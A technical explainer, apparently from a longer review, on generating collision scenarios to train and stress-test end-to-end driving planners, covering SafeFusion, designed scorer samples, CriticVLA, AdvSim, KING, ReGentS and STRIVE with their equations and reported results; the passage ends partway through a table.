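M0 would have ranked above M4 in an open-loop test on recorded driving, and it fell behind M1 only when the test examples were perturbed. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the planner DiffusionDrive. When trained on the data that gave it the lowest collision rate in an open-loop adversarial test, DiffusionDrive crashed in 38.8 per cent of closed-loop tests, compared with 37.5 per cent for the original planner.

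### Random perturbations, despite the title

The paper's subtitle includes the words "Synthesizing the Worst", but its perturbations are random, not worst-case. "Worst" refers to bad driving such as collisions.

Perturbation also produces only a narrow range of crashes. Other road users keep to their recorded paths, so a perturbed path can hit only something that was already near the ego vehicle. On an empty street, a half-metre shift produces no collision, and no perturbation can make a van swerve out of the next lane. *ChauffeurNet* concludes that thoroughly exploring rare and difficult scenarios in simulation will be the key to further improvement.

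### Steering the plan away from nearby failures

Failing paths can also be chosen from a list of candidates, rather than relying on random shifts to cause collisions. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes a search of about 16,000 candidate paths for ones that score badly but lie close to the expert's. The search found at least one such path for 85.8 per cent of the training examples. An added loss pushes the planner's output away from these failing paths, but only while the output is near one, so the loss does not keep driving the plan further from the expert's path.

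The strength of the push matters for the same reason as the weights in M2 to M4. *ReWorld* (2026) uses the nearest low-scoring candidate in a similar way and warns that too much repulsion competes with imitation and worsens closed-loop driving.

Adding collisions to the training set seems to achieve little without a signal of this kind. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), fine-tuning the policy TransFuser++ on a CARLA collision dataset slightly lowered its overall performance. When the policy also received a learned estimate of collision risk, its driving score rose 14 per cent above the original. A noisier version of the same estimate made it drive worse, so the signal also has to be accurate.

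### SafeFusion: scoring every path in a crash scenario

Scoring avoids the conflict between imitation and penalties altogether, because the network never has to reproduce a bad path, only recognize one. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, use this idea in SafeFusion, a training method for a planner that picks from a fixed list of four-second paths. They built the list by grouping 700,000 recorded paths into clusters. For every training scenario, a simulator drives each path on the list and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similar measures. The network learns to predict these scores by minimizing

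L = −Σ [s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where s is the simulated score, p is the prediction, and the sum covers all paths and measures. Suppose a path crashes, so that its collision score is s = 0. A prediction of p = 0.8 then costs 1.61, and a prediction of p = 0.1 costs 0.11. No expert has to demonstrate the way out, because the simulator has already found which paths on the list avoid the crash.

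The crashes come from CollisionGen, which generates scenarios where other vehicles drive into the ego vehicle. The language model GPT-4o converts a written description of a crash into a set of vehicles with positions, speeds and manoeuvres. A second model places them on a real road map and generates their motion. Of 53,510 generated scenarios, 2,268 contained a collision with the ego vehicle while the vehicles stayed close to their lanes. In 1,902 of those, at least one path on the list of candidate paths avoided the crash. Wang and colleagues used 1,702 for training and 200 for testing.

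SafeFusion scored 0.415 on the 200 test scenarios, using a version of NAVSIM's score that runs from 0 to 1. This is a reported 56 per cent improvement over Hydra-GT, the planner it builds on, which scored 0.266 when it learned from both imitation and simulated scores. Hydra-GT scored 0.336 when trained without imitation, so dropping imitation accounts for almost half of the gain. Training on collisions raised the score by a further 24 per cent, though some of that may be due to the extra 100 passes of fine-tuning. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0.283.

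Training on collision data did not worsen ordinary driving, where the policy scored 0.832 compared with Hydra-GT's 0.831. This depended on the ratio of regular to collision data, which Wang and colleagues set at ten batches to one. At five to one, the collision score was almost the same, at 0.411, but the regular score fell to 0.802. Merging the datasets without controlling the ratio gave a collision score of only 0.346.

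The test favours SafeFusion because the training and test scenarios come from the same generator, and the simulator that supplied the training scores also grades the test. It is harder in another respect, because the other vehicles follow fixed paths and never brake for the ego vehicle. Wang and colleagues call the test closed-loop, but this is true only of the ego vehicle's motion. SafeFusion averaged 0.625 out of 1 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it still crashed often, even though each scenario had a known way to avoid a collision.

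Wang and colleagues also tested SafeFusion on real recorded scenes selected because Hydra-GT had failed in them, and the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. This overstates the benefit, because almost any planner that makes different mistakes from Hydra-GT would do better on those scenes.

### Placing bad paths next to the boundary

A scorer learns most about a rule from paths that barely keep or barely break it. Two paths a few centimetres apart can receive opposite collision scores, but a good planner proposes few failing paths, which gives the scorer few examples for learning the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that only 8.4 per cent of the paths proposed by the planner MeanFuser fail NAVSIM's at-fault collision check.

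They therefore construct the missing examples from the human driver's path, much as ChauffeurNet does, but choose how far to move it. One set shifts the path sideways towards the edge of the road. The other moves the car further along its original path, towards the vehicle ahead. Each set contains one near miss and three violations of increasing severity. The target gaps to the vehicle ahead are 0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 metres, where a negative gap means contact. The sideways targets depend on how much room the driver had. If the driver stayed 2 metres from the edge, the near miss comes within 0.6 metres of it, and the violations cross it by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres.

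The displacement grows smoothly from zero at the car's current position to its full size 10 metres along the path. A controller in the simulator may smooth out a small displacement, so the program measures the gap on the path the simulated car actually drives. It then searches for the smallest displacement that reaches each target.

Li and colleagues left two planners unchanged and trained a separate scorer for each to pick one of the planner's proposed paths. As a control, they trained the scorers with the same number of randomly placed samples. The table gives scores out of 100 on 12,146 ordinary NAVSIM scenes, and the last column shows what a perfect scorer would achieve.

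| Planner | Planner's own choice | Scorer trained on proposals | Plus random samples | Plus designed samples | Best proposal available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.3 | 89.71 | 89.72 | 90.05 | 95.87 |
| MeanFuser | 89.5 | 90.12 | 90.22 | 90.41 | 94.33 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a scorer. The designed samples add another 0.3 points for each planner, more than the random samples do. The differences are larger than the variation across three training runs. For MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the chosen path caused a collision or left the road fell from 3.70 to 3.35 per cent, a drop of about 43 scenes. Progress and lane keeping became slightly worse.

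Random samples added almost nothing, which argues directly against ChauffeurNet's uniform draws, at least for training a scorer. However, Li and colleagues did not test the scorer in closed loop, and traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the plan. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) also train a scorer on smooth deformations of the recorded path, and use the best deformations as extra targets for the planner. They report the best results among the methods they compared in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, but they used an expanded training set, so the result does not isolate the effect of the deformed paths.

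### Learning to correct a bad path

In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model called CriticVLA to take a flawed path as input and return a better one. The model first proposes a path from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation target. It then writes a short assessment that flags six kinds of risk, including collision, speed and direction, and suggests a correction, such as slowing from 7.4 to 3.5 metres per second. It then adjusts the path. The training target is always the expert's path, so the model can train on paths that lead to a crash without learning to imitate them.

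The training set contains about two million flawed paths from the model's own first stage. Yang and colleagues add 10,895,598 more by corrupting expert paths in CARLA. About 37 per cent of the corrupted paths are 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as the expert's, and another 37 per cent are 0.3 to 0.9 times as fast. About 9 per cent move into a neighbouring lane, a parking lane or the pavement. The remaining 16 per cent, or about 1.8 million, are deliberate collisions.

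To make a collision, the program chooses an object and a moment, bends the route towards the object's position at that moment, and computes the necessary speed:

v = (distance to the object − allowance for the size of both) / time until the crash.

If an object is 22 metres away and the allowance is 2 metres, the ego vehicle must drive at 10 metres per second to cover the remaining 20 metres in 2 seconds. A kinematic bicycle model, which is a simple model of how steering and acceleration move a vehicle, then checks that a car could follow the path.

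Yang and colleagues justify the large number of corrupted paths with a bound. Let Q(A₀) be the quality of the first path, Q(A₁) that of the corrected path and Q* the best possible quality. Let β be the fraction of the gap to Q* that the critic closes on its training paths, and ρ₀ the distance from A₀ to the nearest of those paths. Then

Q(A₁) ≥ βQ* + (1 − β)Q(A₀) − cρ₀,

where c depends on β and on how abruptly quality and corrections change from one path to the next. With β = 0.1, Q* = 1 and Q(A₀) = 0.6, the corrected path scores at least 0.64 if it starts from a training path, and the guarantee weakens with distance. More varied training paths make ρ₀ smaller. The proof requires the critic to improve every training path by at least β, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate only an average, of about 0.1. The bound therefore explains the design but does not guarantee an improvement on the road.

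They tested the model in closed loop on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, with three runs per version. The first stage alone completed 70.6 per cent of routes successfully. Adding the critic without the corrupted paths raised this to 72.27 per cent, and adding the corrupted paths raised it to 73.33 per cent, a further gain of about two routes. The corrupted paths also doubled the training samples per epoch, from 480,000 to 960,000, so the extra training may explain some of that gain. The driving score, which also accounts for partial progress and infractions, rose only from 87.97 to 88.02.

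Yang and colleagues report much larger gains on some types of scenario. Success at merging into fast-moving traffic rose from 20 to 100 per cent, though each type has only five routes. The critic made driving worse in other types. Around roadworks, the car may need to move half a metre to the left, and the critic's advice to "adjust direction to the left" can make it overcorrect and hit the cones.

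## Searching for the traffic behaviour that makes the policy crash

Perturbing the ego vehicle's path does not change how other road users drive. CollisionGen generates crashes that other vehicles cause, but does not tailor them to a particular policy's weaknesses. A more targeted approach is to run the policy in simulated traffic and adjust how the other vehicles drive until the policy crashes.

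The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls this search adversarial falsification. According to the survey, the main difficulty is finding scenarios that expose failures and could happen in real traffic.

### Scenario generation as an optimization problem

The search keeps the road map, the ego vehicle's route and the policy fixed. It usually also fixes where every vehicle starts and how fast it is going. It varies the steering and acceleration of each adversary at each time step. For four cars over 80 steps, that makes 640 numbers. If θ stands for all these numbers and S(θ) for the simulated run they produce, the problem is to find

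θ* = arg min C(S(θ)),

where the cost C falls as the run gets closer to a crash. This is the worst-case perturbation from the first section with the sign reversed, so that a low cost means a high risk.

The program simulates a run, computes its cost, changes θ and simulates again. It stops when the ego vehicle collides with something or the computing budget runs out. A run doesn't count as a success if an adversary has left the road or hit another adversary.

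Searching over controls instead of positions keeps the motion drivable. An optimizer that could place a car anywhere would soon make it jump sideways into the ego vehicle. A kinematic bicycle model prevents this because the car can only move forward along its heading, which changes only as fast as its steering and speed allow.

Search methods differ in how they choose the next θ. Black-box optimization uses only the outcomes of earlier runs. Gradient-based search also calculates how a small change in each control would change the cost, which requires a differentiable simulation.

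### AdvSim: searching by trial and error

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) used black-box optimization to attack complete driving systems, from raw lidar data to planned path. It started from six-second excerpts of real drives in North American cities, chosen because many of the ego vehicle's possible paths would have led to a collision.

The program first picks a vehicle to perturb, such as the closest one that could reach the ego vehicle. It samples a set of drivable paths for this vehicle and rejects any that would hit another road user or the ego vehicle as the human originally drove it. The optimizer then proposes a change to the vehicle's starting state and to its acceleration and curvature at each step. The bicycle model converts the proposal into a path, and the program replaces that path with the nearest one left in the set. The driving system plans its response, the program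 scores the plan, and the optimizer uses all the scores so far to make its next proposal. Because the colliding paths were rejected, the ego vehicle can always avoid the perturbed vehicle by driving as the human did.

Moving a vehicle also changes the scan that the ego vehicle's lidar, a laser distance sensor, would have recorded. The program deletes the vehicle's points from its old position and fills the gap with simulated points from the background behind it. It then adds simulated points for the vehicle at its new position and deletes the real points that the vehicle now hides. The rest of the scan stays as recorded, which saves time and keeps most of the data real. These edits matter because a vehicle can cause a crash just by blocking the view. In one example, changing a bus's path led the system to hit a pedestrian crossing nearby.

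The optimizer maximizes

L = distance from the human driver's path + collision cost + cost of rule violations and discomfort.

For most experiments, Wang and colleagues dropped the third term because they cared most about collisions. Without that term, the objective produced a collision for the planner P3 in 32.0 per cent of 409 test scenarios. Simply minimizing the closest distance to the ego vehicle produced one in 13.5 per cent, and P3 crashed in 8.5 per cent of the unaltered scenarios.

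Averaged over four driving systems, the collision rate rose from 13.9 to 32.8 per cent of scenarios. This is an increase of about 136 per cent, although the paper gives it as over 200 per cent. The test is open-loop, so each system receives one second of lidar data, plans the next five seconds and then follows that plan without revising it. A real system would plan again many times in that period and might avoid some of these crashes.

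Wang and colleagues compared five search methods on P3:

| Search method | How it picks the next trial | Trials per scenario | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | Fits a statistical model to past trials and picks a promising point | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | Keeps and varies the best of a population | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| NES | Estimates a gradient from many nearby trials | 400 | 19.1% |
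| Random search | Tries random directions, one at a time | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | Estimates a gradient, reusing earlier estimates | 100 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimization did best with the fewest trials. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space and to an objective function that changes abruptly, which makes gradients hard to estimate from trials.

The crashes were partly specific to the system under attack. Scenarios found against P3 made the planner PLT crash in 22.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.6 per cent for scenarios found against PLT itself. Scenarios found against a plain imitation policy made P3 crash in only 6.8 per cent of cases, less than in unaltered traffic. A collection of crashes generated against one policy may therefore be a poor measure of another policy's safety.

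### KING: simulating the crash step by step

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) replaced trial and error with gradients calculated through the equations of vehicle motion. Its name comes from "kinematics gradients". It mainly targeted AIM-BEV, an imitation policy that receives a top-down picture of the road and surrounding vehicles instead of camera images.

Each search begins with ordinary traffic, in which a privileged expert drives one, two or four vehicles along routes that pass near the ego vehicle's. Their controls become the starting value of θ. The program simulates 20 seconds in 80 steps. At each step, it draws the top-down picture, and AIM-BEV predicts four future positions, which a controller turns into steering and acceleration. The adversaries apply their stored controls, and the bicycle model moves all the vehicles. Unlike in AdvSim, the policy can react to an adversary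 throughout the run.

At the end of the run, the program computes

C = φ_ego + λ φ_adv + γ φ_road.

The first term pulls an adversary towards the ego vehicle:

φ_ego = minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ d(ego, i, t),

where d(ego, i, t) is the distance in metres between the nearest edges of the ego vehicle and adversary i at step t. If two adversaries are on average 9 and 14 metres away, the term equals 9, and only the nearer one affects it. Without the minimum, all the adversaries would converge on the ego vehicle at once.

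The second term keeps adversaries from hitting one another:

φ_adv = −min(smallest d(i, j, t) over all pairs of adversaries and all steps, 1.25).

If two adversaries come within half a metre of each other, the term is −0.5. Moving them apart lowers the cost until they are 1.25 metres apart, after which the term has no further effect.

The third term keeps adversaries on the road:

φ_road = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ Σ_c G(c, i, t),

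where G measures how much off-road area lies close to corner c of adversary i at step t. To calculate it, the program blurs the edge of the road, so the penalty begins to grow before the vehicle leaves the road. It becomes large when a corner is within about half a metre of the edge.

*Supplementary Material for KING* (2022) gives the weights for four adversaries as λ = 3 and γ = 20. With all three terms, 78.75 per cent of the four-adversary searches found a valid crash. This fell to 66.25 per cent without the road term and to 57.5 per cent without the term that keeps adversaries apart. These two terms help because a crash does not count if an adversary has broken the rules on the way to it.

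### The direct and indirect gradient paths

An adversary's action can change its distance from the ego vehicle in two ways. Braking changes where the adversary itself will be. It also changes what the policy observes, which may make the ego vehicle brake or swerve. Let a be one of the adversary's actions, x the adversary's path and y the ego vehicle's path. By the chain rule,

dC/da = (∂C/∂x)(dx/da) + (∂C/∂y)(dy/dx)(dx/da).

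The first product is the direct path, which needs only the derivative of the bicycle model. The second is the indirect path, which requires differentiating the picture given to the policy and the policy's whole neural network at every step of the run.

KING drops the indirect path. The ego policy still reacts to the adversaries in every simulation run, but the optimizer treats the ego vehicle's latest trajectory as fixed when it updates the adversaries' controls.

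Here is an invented example in one dimension. Two cars travel in the same lane at 20 metres per second, with the adversary 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The adversary brakes at b metres per second squared for two seconds, and the cost is the gap at the end. Suppose that the policy responds by braking a quarter as hard. The gap is then

12 − ½ · b · 2² + ½ · (b/4) · 2² = 12 − 1.5b.

With the ego vehicle's path treated as fixed, only the term −½ · b · 2² = −2b varies, so the direct gradient is −2. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore adds 2 to b at each update:

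| Update | Adversary's braking, b | Gap in the new simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1 | 2 m/s² | 9 m |
| 2 | 4 m/s² | 6 m |
| 3 | 6 m/s² | 3 m |
| 4 | 8 m/s² | 0 m |

The true gradient is −1.5, so the direct gradient has the right sign but is too large in magnitude. It predicts that each update will close the gap by 4 metres, but the gap closes by only 3. Since the program simulates the policy again after each update, the next step starts from the correct gap, and the search still reaches a collision.

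In KING, each adversary has 80 separate acceleration values instead of one, and the early ones usually matter more. Over a two-second period, braking by an extra 1 metre per second squared for the first quarter of a second leaves the adversary almost half a metre further back at the end. Braking by the same amount for only the last quarter of a second puts it about 3 centimetres back.

The approximation fails if the policy reacts strongly enough. If the policy brakes 25 per cent harder than the car ahead, the gap becomes 12 + 0.5b, so harder braking by the car ahead makes a crash less likely. The direct gradient is still −2, so the search continues in the wrong direction. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to matter more as policies become more robust, though they did not test this.

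For AIM-BEV, leaving out the indirect path reduced the average time per iteration from 3.26 to 1.90 seconds, so a budget of 180 seconds allows about 95 iterations instead of 55. The gradients through the policy's input also grew so large that the program had to limit their size. In a preliminary comparison with equal numbers of iterations, the two versions found crashes about equally often, so the main advantage of leaving out the indirect path is speed.

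### How much gradients help

Hanselmann and colleagues compared KING with five black-box methods on 80 routes through junctions in four CARLA towns. They searched each route with one, two and four adversaries, for a total of 240 searches per method. Each search could run for up to 180 seconds on one graphics processor. The table shows the share of searches that found a valid crash, and the average computing time needed to find crashes in half of the scenarios.

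| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path only | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 7.8 s |
| KING, both paths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 14.1 s |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 8.2 s |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.7 s |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 14.3 s |
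| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 15.8 s |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | not reached |

CMA-ES, the best black-box method, draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. SimBA is a greedy random search that keeps a change only if it helps.

According to the paper's abstract, KING has a 20 per cent higher success rate than black-box optimization. This is a relative increase, from 68.3 to 82.5 per cent. The absolute difference is 14 percentage points, or 34 of the 240 searches.

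Dropping the indirect path made less difference. The figure for both paths comes from the version published at the ECCV conference. Hanselmann and colleagues reported 75.8 per cent in their preprint, so the advantage of the direct path alone shrank from 6.7 to 3.3 points. The remaining gap is eight searches out of 240, which could be chance, and with four adversaries, using both paths found one more crash than using the direct path alone. The two methods differ much more clearly in speed.

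Random search found a crash in two thirds of scenarios, which came within two percentage points of CMA-ES and beat Bayesian optimization. Each trial took 1.38 seconds, so it could make about 130 attempts at each scenario. An even simpler method took the adversary that came closest to a crash and randomly shifted its position and heading one or two seconds beforehand. With four adversaries, this caused valid crashes in 43 to 61 per cent of scenarios, depending on the size and timing of the shift.

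These results reflect the weakness of AIM-BEV as much as the strength of the searches. AIM-BEV had seemed competent in ordinary CARLA traffic, crashing on 2.4 per cent of one set of test routes and on 17.5 per cent of crowded junctions designed to be difficult. Yet small random changes to the traffic were often enough to make it crash. When a policy is this fragile, differences in how often search methods find a crash come mostly from the hardest scenarios. KING's advantage came from the scenarios in which the black-box methods never succeeded. It was hardly faster than CMA-ES at finding the first half of the crashes, and slightly slower with one or two adversaries, although with four adversaries and 640 numbers to choose it was about a third faster.

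KING and AdvSim rank the black-box methods differently. Bayesian optimization found almost twice as many crashes as random search in AdvSim, but slightly fewer in KING. Part of the difference is in the names, because KING's table lists AdvSim's random search as SimBA. But Bayesian optimization beat SimBA by less than a point in KING, so the names don't explain all of it. The two studies also used different policies, budgets and traffic, and only AdvSim restricted its search to a set of sampled paths. Neither ranking can be assumed to hold for another policy or simulator.

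### Attacking a policy that drives from camera and lidar

KING's shortcut can also attack policies whose inputs are not differentiable. TransFuser receives camera images and lidar data from CARLA's graphics engine. The engine can draw what the car would see with a van in a given position, but it cannot calculate how each pixel would change if the van moved by a centimetre, so the indirect path is unavailable.

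The direct path requires no information about how TransFuser reached its decision. In each run, CARLA produces the images and lidar data, TransFuser plans from them, and the bicycle model moves the vehicles. The program then uses both vehicles' trajectories to calculate how to change the adversary's controls. In one of the resulting crashes, TransFuser failed to slow down for a vehicle that had stopped inside a junction.

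With four adversaries, KING made TransFuser crash in about 80 per cent of scenarios, roughly the same rate as for AIM-BEV. Hanselmann and colleagues did not run the black-box methods on TransFuser, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed. Random search might also have done well, since TransFuser crashed more often than AIM-BEV in ordinary traffic.

Rendering every run still takes a lot of compute, even when the program does not have to differentiate it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* avoids this by searching against a small, differentiable copy of the planner. The search took about 30 GPU-hours for 50 scenes, compared with an estimated 4,300 GPU-hours for gradient-free search with the real planner.

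### Where the distance cost misleads the search

KING caused fewer crashes when the starting traffic came from real roads. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) reimplemented KING in Waymax, a differentiable simulator that replays traffic recorded by Waymo. They attacked a version of AIM-BEV in 200 recorded scenarios with up to 32 vehicles. KING caused a crash in 49.0 per cent of the scenarios that had been free of collisions, compared with about 80 per cent in its original setting. The policy, simulator and search settings also changed, so the real traffic may not account for the whole drop.

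Yin and colleagues trace several failures to the distance cost φ_ego. Because its minimum selects the adversary that is nearest on average, the search can settle on one vehicle in the first iteration and never switch to another. In one scenario, it kept trying to move a stationary car, although a car turning at the junction would have been a better adversary.

Averaging over time causes a different problem. A crash requires contact at only one moment, but an adversary lowers the cost by staying close throughout the run. Suppose one adversary follows the ego vehicle at a distance of 3 metres for 20 seconds, and another approaches from far away and narrowly misses it. The first has the lower cost, although a small change of timing would make the second crash. In an example from real traffic, the search pulled a right-turning car back towards the ego vehicle, although changing only the car's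 approach to the junction could have caused a collision.

The steering gradient can also point the wrong way. For example, an adversary may be just ahead of the ego vehicle and heading slightly to the left. Turning further left slows its progress along the road, which slightly reduces its distance from the ego vehicle, so gradient descent turns it left. The new heading strengthens this effect at the next update, and the car ends up swinging away from the ego vehicle when it could have braked instead.

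ReGentS blocks steering updates for adversaries in this position. It also excludes stationary vehicles and most vehicles directly behind the ego vehicle, which would tend to rear-end it. With these rules, the search succeeded in 60.4 per cent of scenarios, up from 49.0 per cent, despite having fewer adversaries to choose from. This suggests that many of KING's failures came from how it searched and not from a lack of possible crashes.

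### What a successful or failed search proves

Neither AdvSim nor KING is guaranteed to find the worst case. AdvSim returns the most harmful path it tried. KING stops at the first collision, so a light scrape ends the search just as a head-on crash would. Gradient descent can also get stuck where every small change worsens the objective, even though a completely different manoeuvre would cause a crash. Hanselmann and colleagues tried L-BFGS, an optimizer that also estimates how the gradient changes. It found crashes in 65 per cent of the four-adversary searches, compared with 78.75 per cent for their usual optimizer. They attribute the lower rate to L-BFGS's slower iterations and its tendency to get stuck in local minima.

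A failed search is even weaker evidence, because it does not show that the policy is safe. KING found no crash in 42 of its 240 searches, but its results suggest that crashes were possible in some of them. More adversaries should offer more ways to cause a crash, yet KING's success rate fell from 86.3 per cent with one adversary to 78.8 per cent with four. AdvSim's collision rate similarly fell from 33.5 per cent with two perturbed vehicles to 26.9 per cent with five. The extra vehicles gave the optimizer more variables to set, which made the search harder without making the policy safer.

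The starting traffic also limits which crashes the search can find. If no vehicle begins close enough to reach the ego vehicle, no choice of controls can cause a crash. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches over the starting scene rather than the vehicles' controls. It uses reinforcement learning to train a scene generator on scores from simulated runs, so the method does not need a differentiable simulator.

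Finally, only a search's cost and constraints keep its traffic plausible. KING's cost keeps vehicles on the road but not in their lanes. Some of its adversaries drive into oncoming traffic or change lanes for no apparent reason, including some that never come near the ego vehicle. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest penalizing distance from the lane centre, but warn that this could reduce the number and variety of crashes. They instead left the search fairly free and afterwards kept only the crashes that a privileged expert could avoid. STRIVE, developed at about the same time, restricts the search itself with a learned model of how traffic moves.

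## Keeping generated collisions realistic and avoidable

A search that rewards only collisions can produce unrealistic or unavoidable cases, which are useless for training. In an unrealistic case, a car two lanes away might swerve across the road at full speed and hit the ego vehicle. A policy trained on many such cases may start braking for every car it passes. In an unavoidable case, cars might close in from the front, the back and both sides at once, so that the ego vehicle cannot avoid being hit.

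A collision case is realistic if real road users could plausibly behave as its vehicles do, and avoidable if the ego vehicle could have followed some drivable path without crashing. A generator needs to check each property separately because a case can have one without the other. For example, it is realistic for an inattentive lorry driver to run into the back of a queue, but if the ego vehicle is the last car in that queue, it can't avoid the crash. Few people would call it realistic for a car to roll slowly across a pavement and into the road, but the ego vehicle can avoid that collision just by braking.

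### How STRIVE models ordinary traffic

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with a method called STRIVE. It searches for collisions using a neural network that has learned how traffic moves, then searches for a way to avoid them.

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses each example into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and learns to rebuild the example from it. A variational autoencoder also learns which latent vectors are likely. A conditional one also receives context, which here is the map and the past two seconds of every vehicle's motion. The latent vector then only has to encode what the context doesn't determine, such as whether a car at a junction will wait or pull out.

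The network has an encoder, a prior and a decoder. The encoder takes a vehicle's past and its recorded future, and compresses them into a distribution over latent vectors. The prior takes only the past and the map, and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over the latent vectors that would be typical for each vehicle. The decoder takes one latent vector per vehicle and produces six seconds of motion in half-second steps. At each step, it uses the positions of all the vehicles to predict how each will accelerate and turn, so the vehicles react to one another. It then moves them with a kinematic bicycle model.

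Training minimizes

L = reconstruction error + w₁ · KL(encoder, prior) + w₂ · collision penalty.

Minimizing the reconstruction error makes decoded paths match recorded ones. Minimizing the KL divergence pulls the encoder's and the prior's distributions together, so that the prior gives high probability to latent vectors that encode real driving. The collision penalty discourages predicted futures in which vehicles overlap or the recording car leaves the drivable area.

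### Searching for a collision in latent space

Each search starts from an eight-second excerpt from nuScenes, keeps the first two seconds fixed, and changes the other six. It begins with latent vectors that reproduce the recording, then adjusts them over 200 iterations. In each iteration, the decoder turns the latent vectors into paths, the real planner drives in response to the other vehicles, and the program computes a loss and its gradient.

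The decoder has learned from real traffic, so latent vectors near those of real driving should produce ordinary manoeuvres. This is the advantage of searching over latent vectors instead of directly over a vehicle's acceleration and turning. Each latent vector has 32 numbers, while a direct search would need only 24, two for each of the 12 steps.

The planner itself may be ordinary program code that provides no gradients. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too, and adjusts it so that the decoded ego path matches the path the planner actually drove:

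minimize ‖decoded ego path − planner's path‖² − α log p(z),

where z is the ego vehicle's latent vector, p(z) is its probability under the prior, and α is very small. The decoded path then serves as a differentiable stand-in for the planner. KING ignores the ego vehicle's reaction when it computes gradients, whereas this stand-in can react to an adversary, though only as the traffic model would.

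By the end of the search, the stand-in's path was on average 1.23 metres from the real path of a rule-based planner whose car was 4.1 metres long. An error that large can turn a predicted crash into a near miss. The average covers only searches that ended in an avoidable crash, so it leaves out any that failed because the stand-in was wrong.

Unlike AdvSim, STRIVE does not pick an adversary in advance. Its collision cost is

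L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δ(i, t) · d(i, t)²,

where d(i, t) is the distance in metres between vehicle i and the stand-in at step t, and the weights are

δ(i, t) = exp(−d(i, t)) / (sum of exp(−d) over all vehicles and steps).

Suppose there is only one time step, with three vehicles 2, 5 and 10 metres away. Their weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003, so the search mostly moves the nearest vehicle closer. If another vehicle becomes the nearest in a later iteration, the weight shifts to it. The weights also cover time steps, so the search can concentrate on one moment, whereas KING averages the distance over the whole run.

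STRIVE sets the weight to zero for any vehicle behind the ego vehicle, because otherwise the search would often produce deliberate rear-end collisions. The search still produced them indirectly, by making a car ahead brake suddenly so that the planner braked too and a third car hit it from behind. STRIVE adds another penalty to discourage such crashes.

### Relaxing the prior for the adversary

A further cost term penalizes unlikely behaviour:

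L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log p(zᵢ).

If all N vehicles had the same weight, this term would hinder the search, because the training recordings contain no collisions and a vehicle that drives into the ego vehicle is therefore unlikely under the model. STRIVE lowers the weight wᵢ for vehicles that are likely to become the adversary, from 1 to as little as 0.005. In the example with three cars, the nearest gets a weight of about 0.05 and the second 0.95, so unusual behaviour is penalised about 18 times less for the nearest car than for the second. Other terms keep vehicles close to their original behaviour, off the pavement and away from one another.

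As a result, the prior places the weakest restraint on the vehicle whose behaviour most needs to be plausible. Rempe and colleagues tested the effect of removing the relaxation in searches against their rule-based planner. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood of the adversary's latent vector, where lower values mean more typical driving.

| Version of the search | Scenes with a collision | Collisions with a known way out | Adversary's unlikelihood |
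|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.4% | 86.8% | 556 |
| No pull towards original behaviour | 34.6% | 80.1% | 612 |
| Same, and prior not relaxed | 30.5% | 76.1% | 110 |
| Same, and all vehicles attack at once | 45.9% | 58.1% | 231 |

The second and third rows differ only in the relaxation, which raised the collision rate by about four percentage points but made the adversaries far less typical. A stricter prior may therefore be better for generating realistic training cases, even though it produces fewer collisions. The comparison is rough because each row describes a different set of crashes.

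The last row shows that a search can easily produce boxed-in cases. When every vehicle tried to hit the ego vehicle at every step, collisions became much more common, but the ego vehicle had no known way to avoid over 40 per cent of them.

### What the learned prior improved

A filter selected about 500 promising scenes from 1,200, requiring, for example, that another vehicle could plausibly come within 10 metres of the ego vehicle. The rule-based planner, which follows lanes and cannot switch between them, collided in 1.2 per cent of the selected scenes before optimization and 27.4 per cent after. Optimization raised the number of crashes from about 6 to about 136, of which about 118 were avoidable.

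KING's higher success rate isn't comparable, because it attacked a different policy in much longer runs.

To find out what the traffic model contributed, Rempe and colleagues built a simpler search that adjusts one chosen vehicle's acceleration and turning through the bicycle model. They compared the two methods in 139 scenes where both caused a crash.

| Measure | Bicycle-model search | STRIVE |
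|---|---|---|
| Adversary's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
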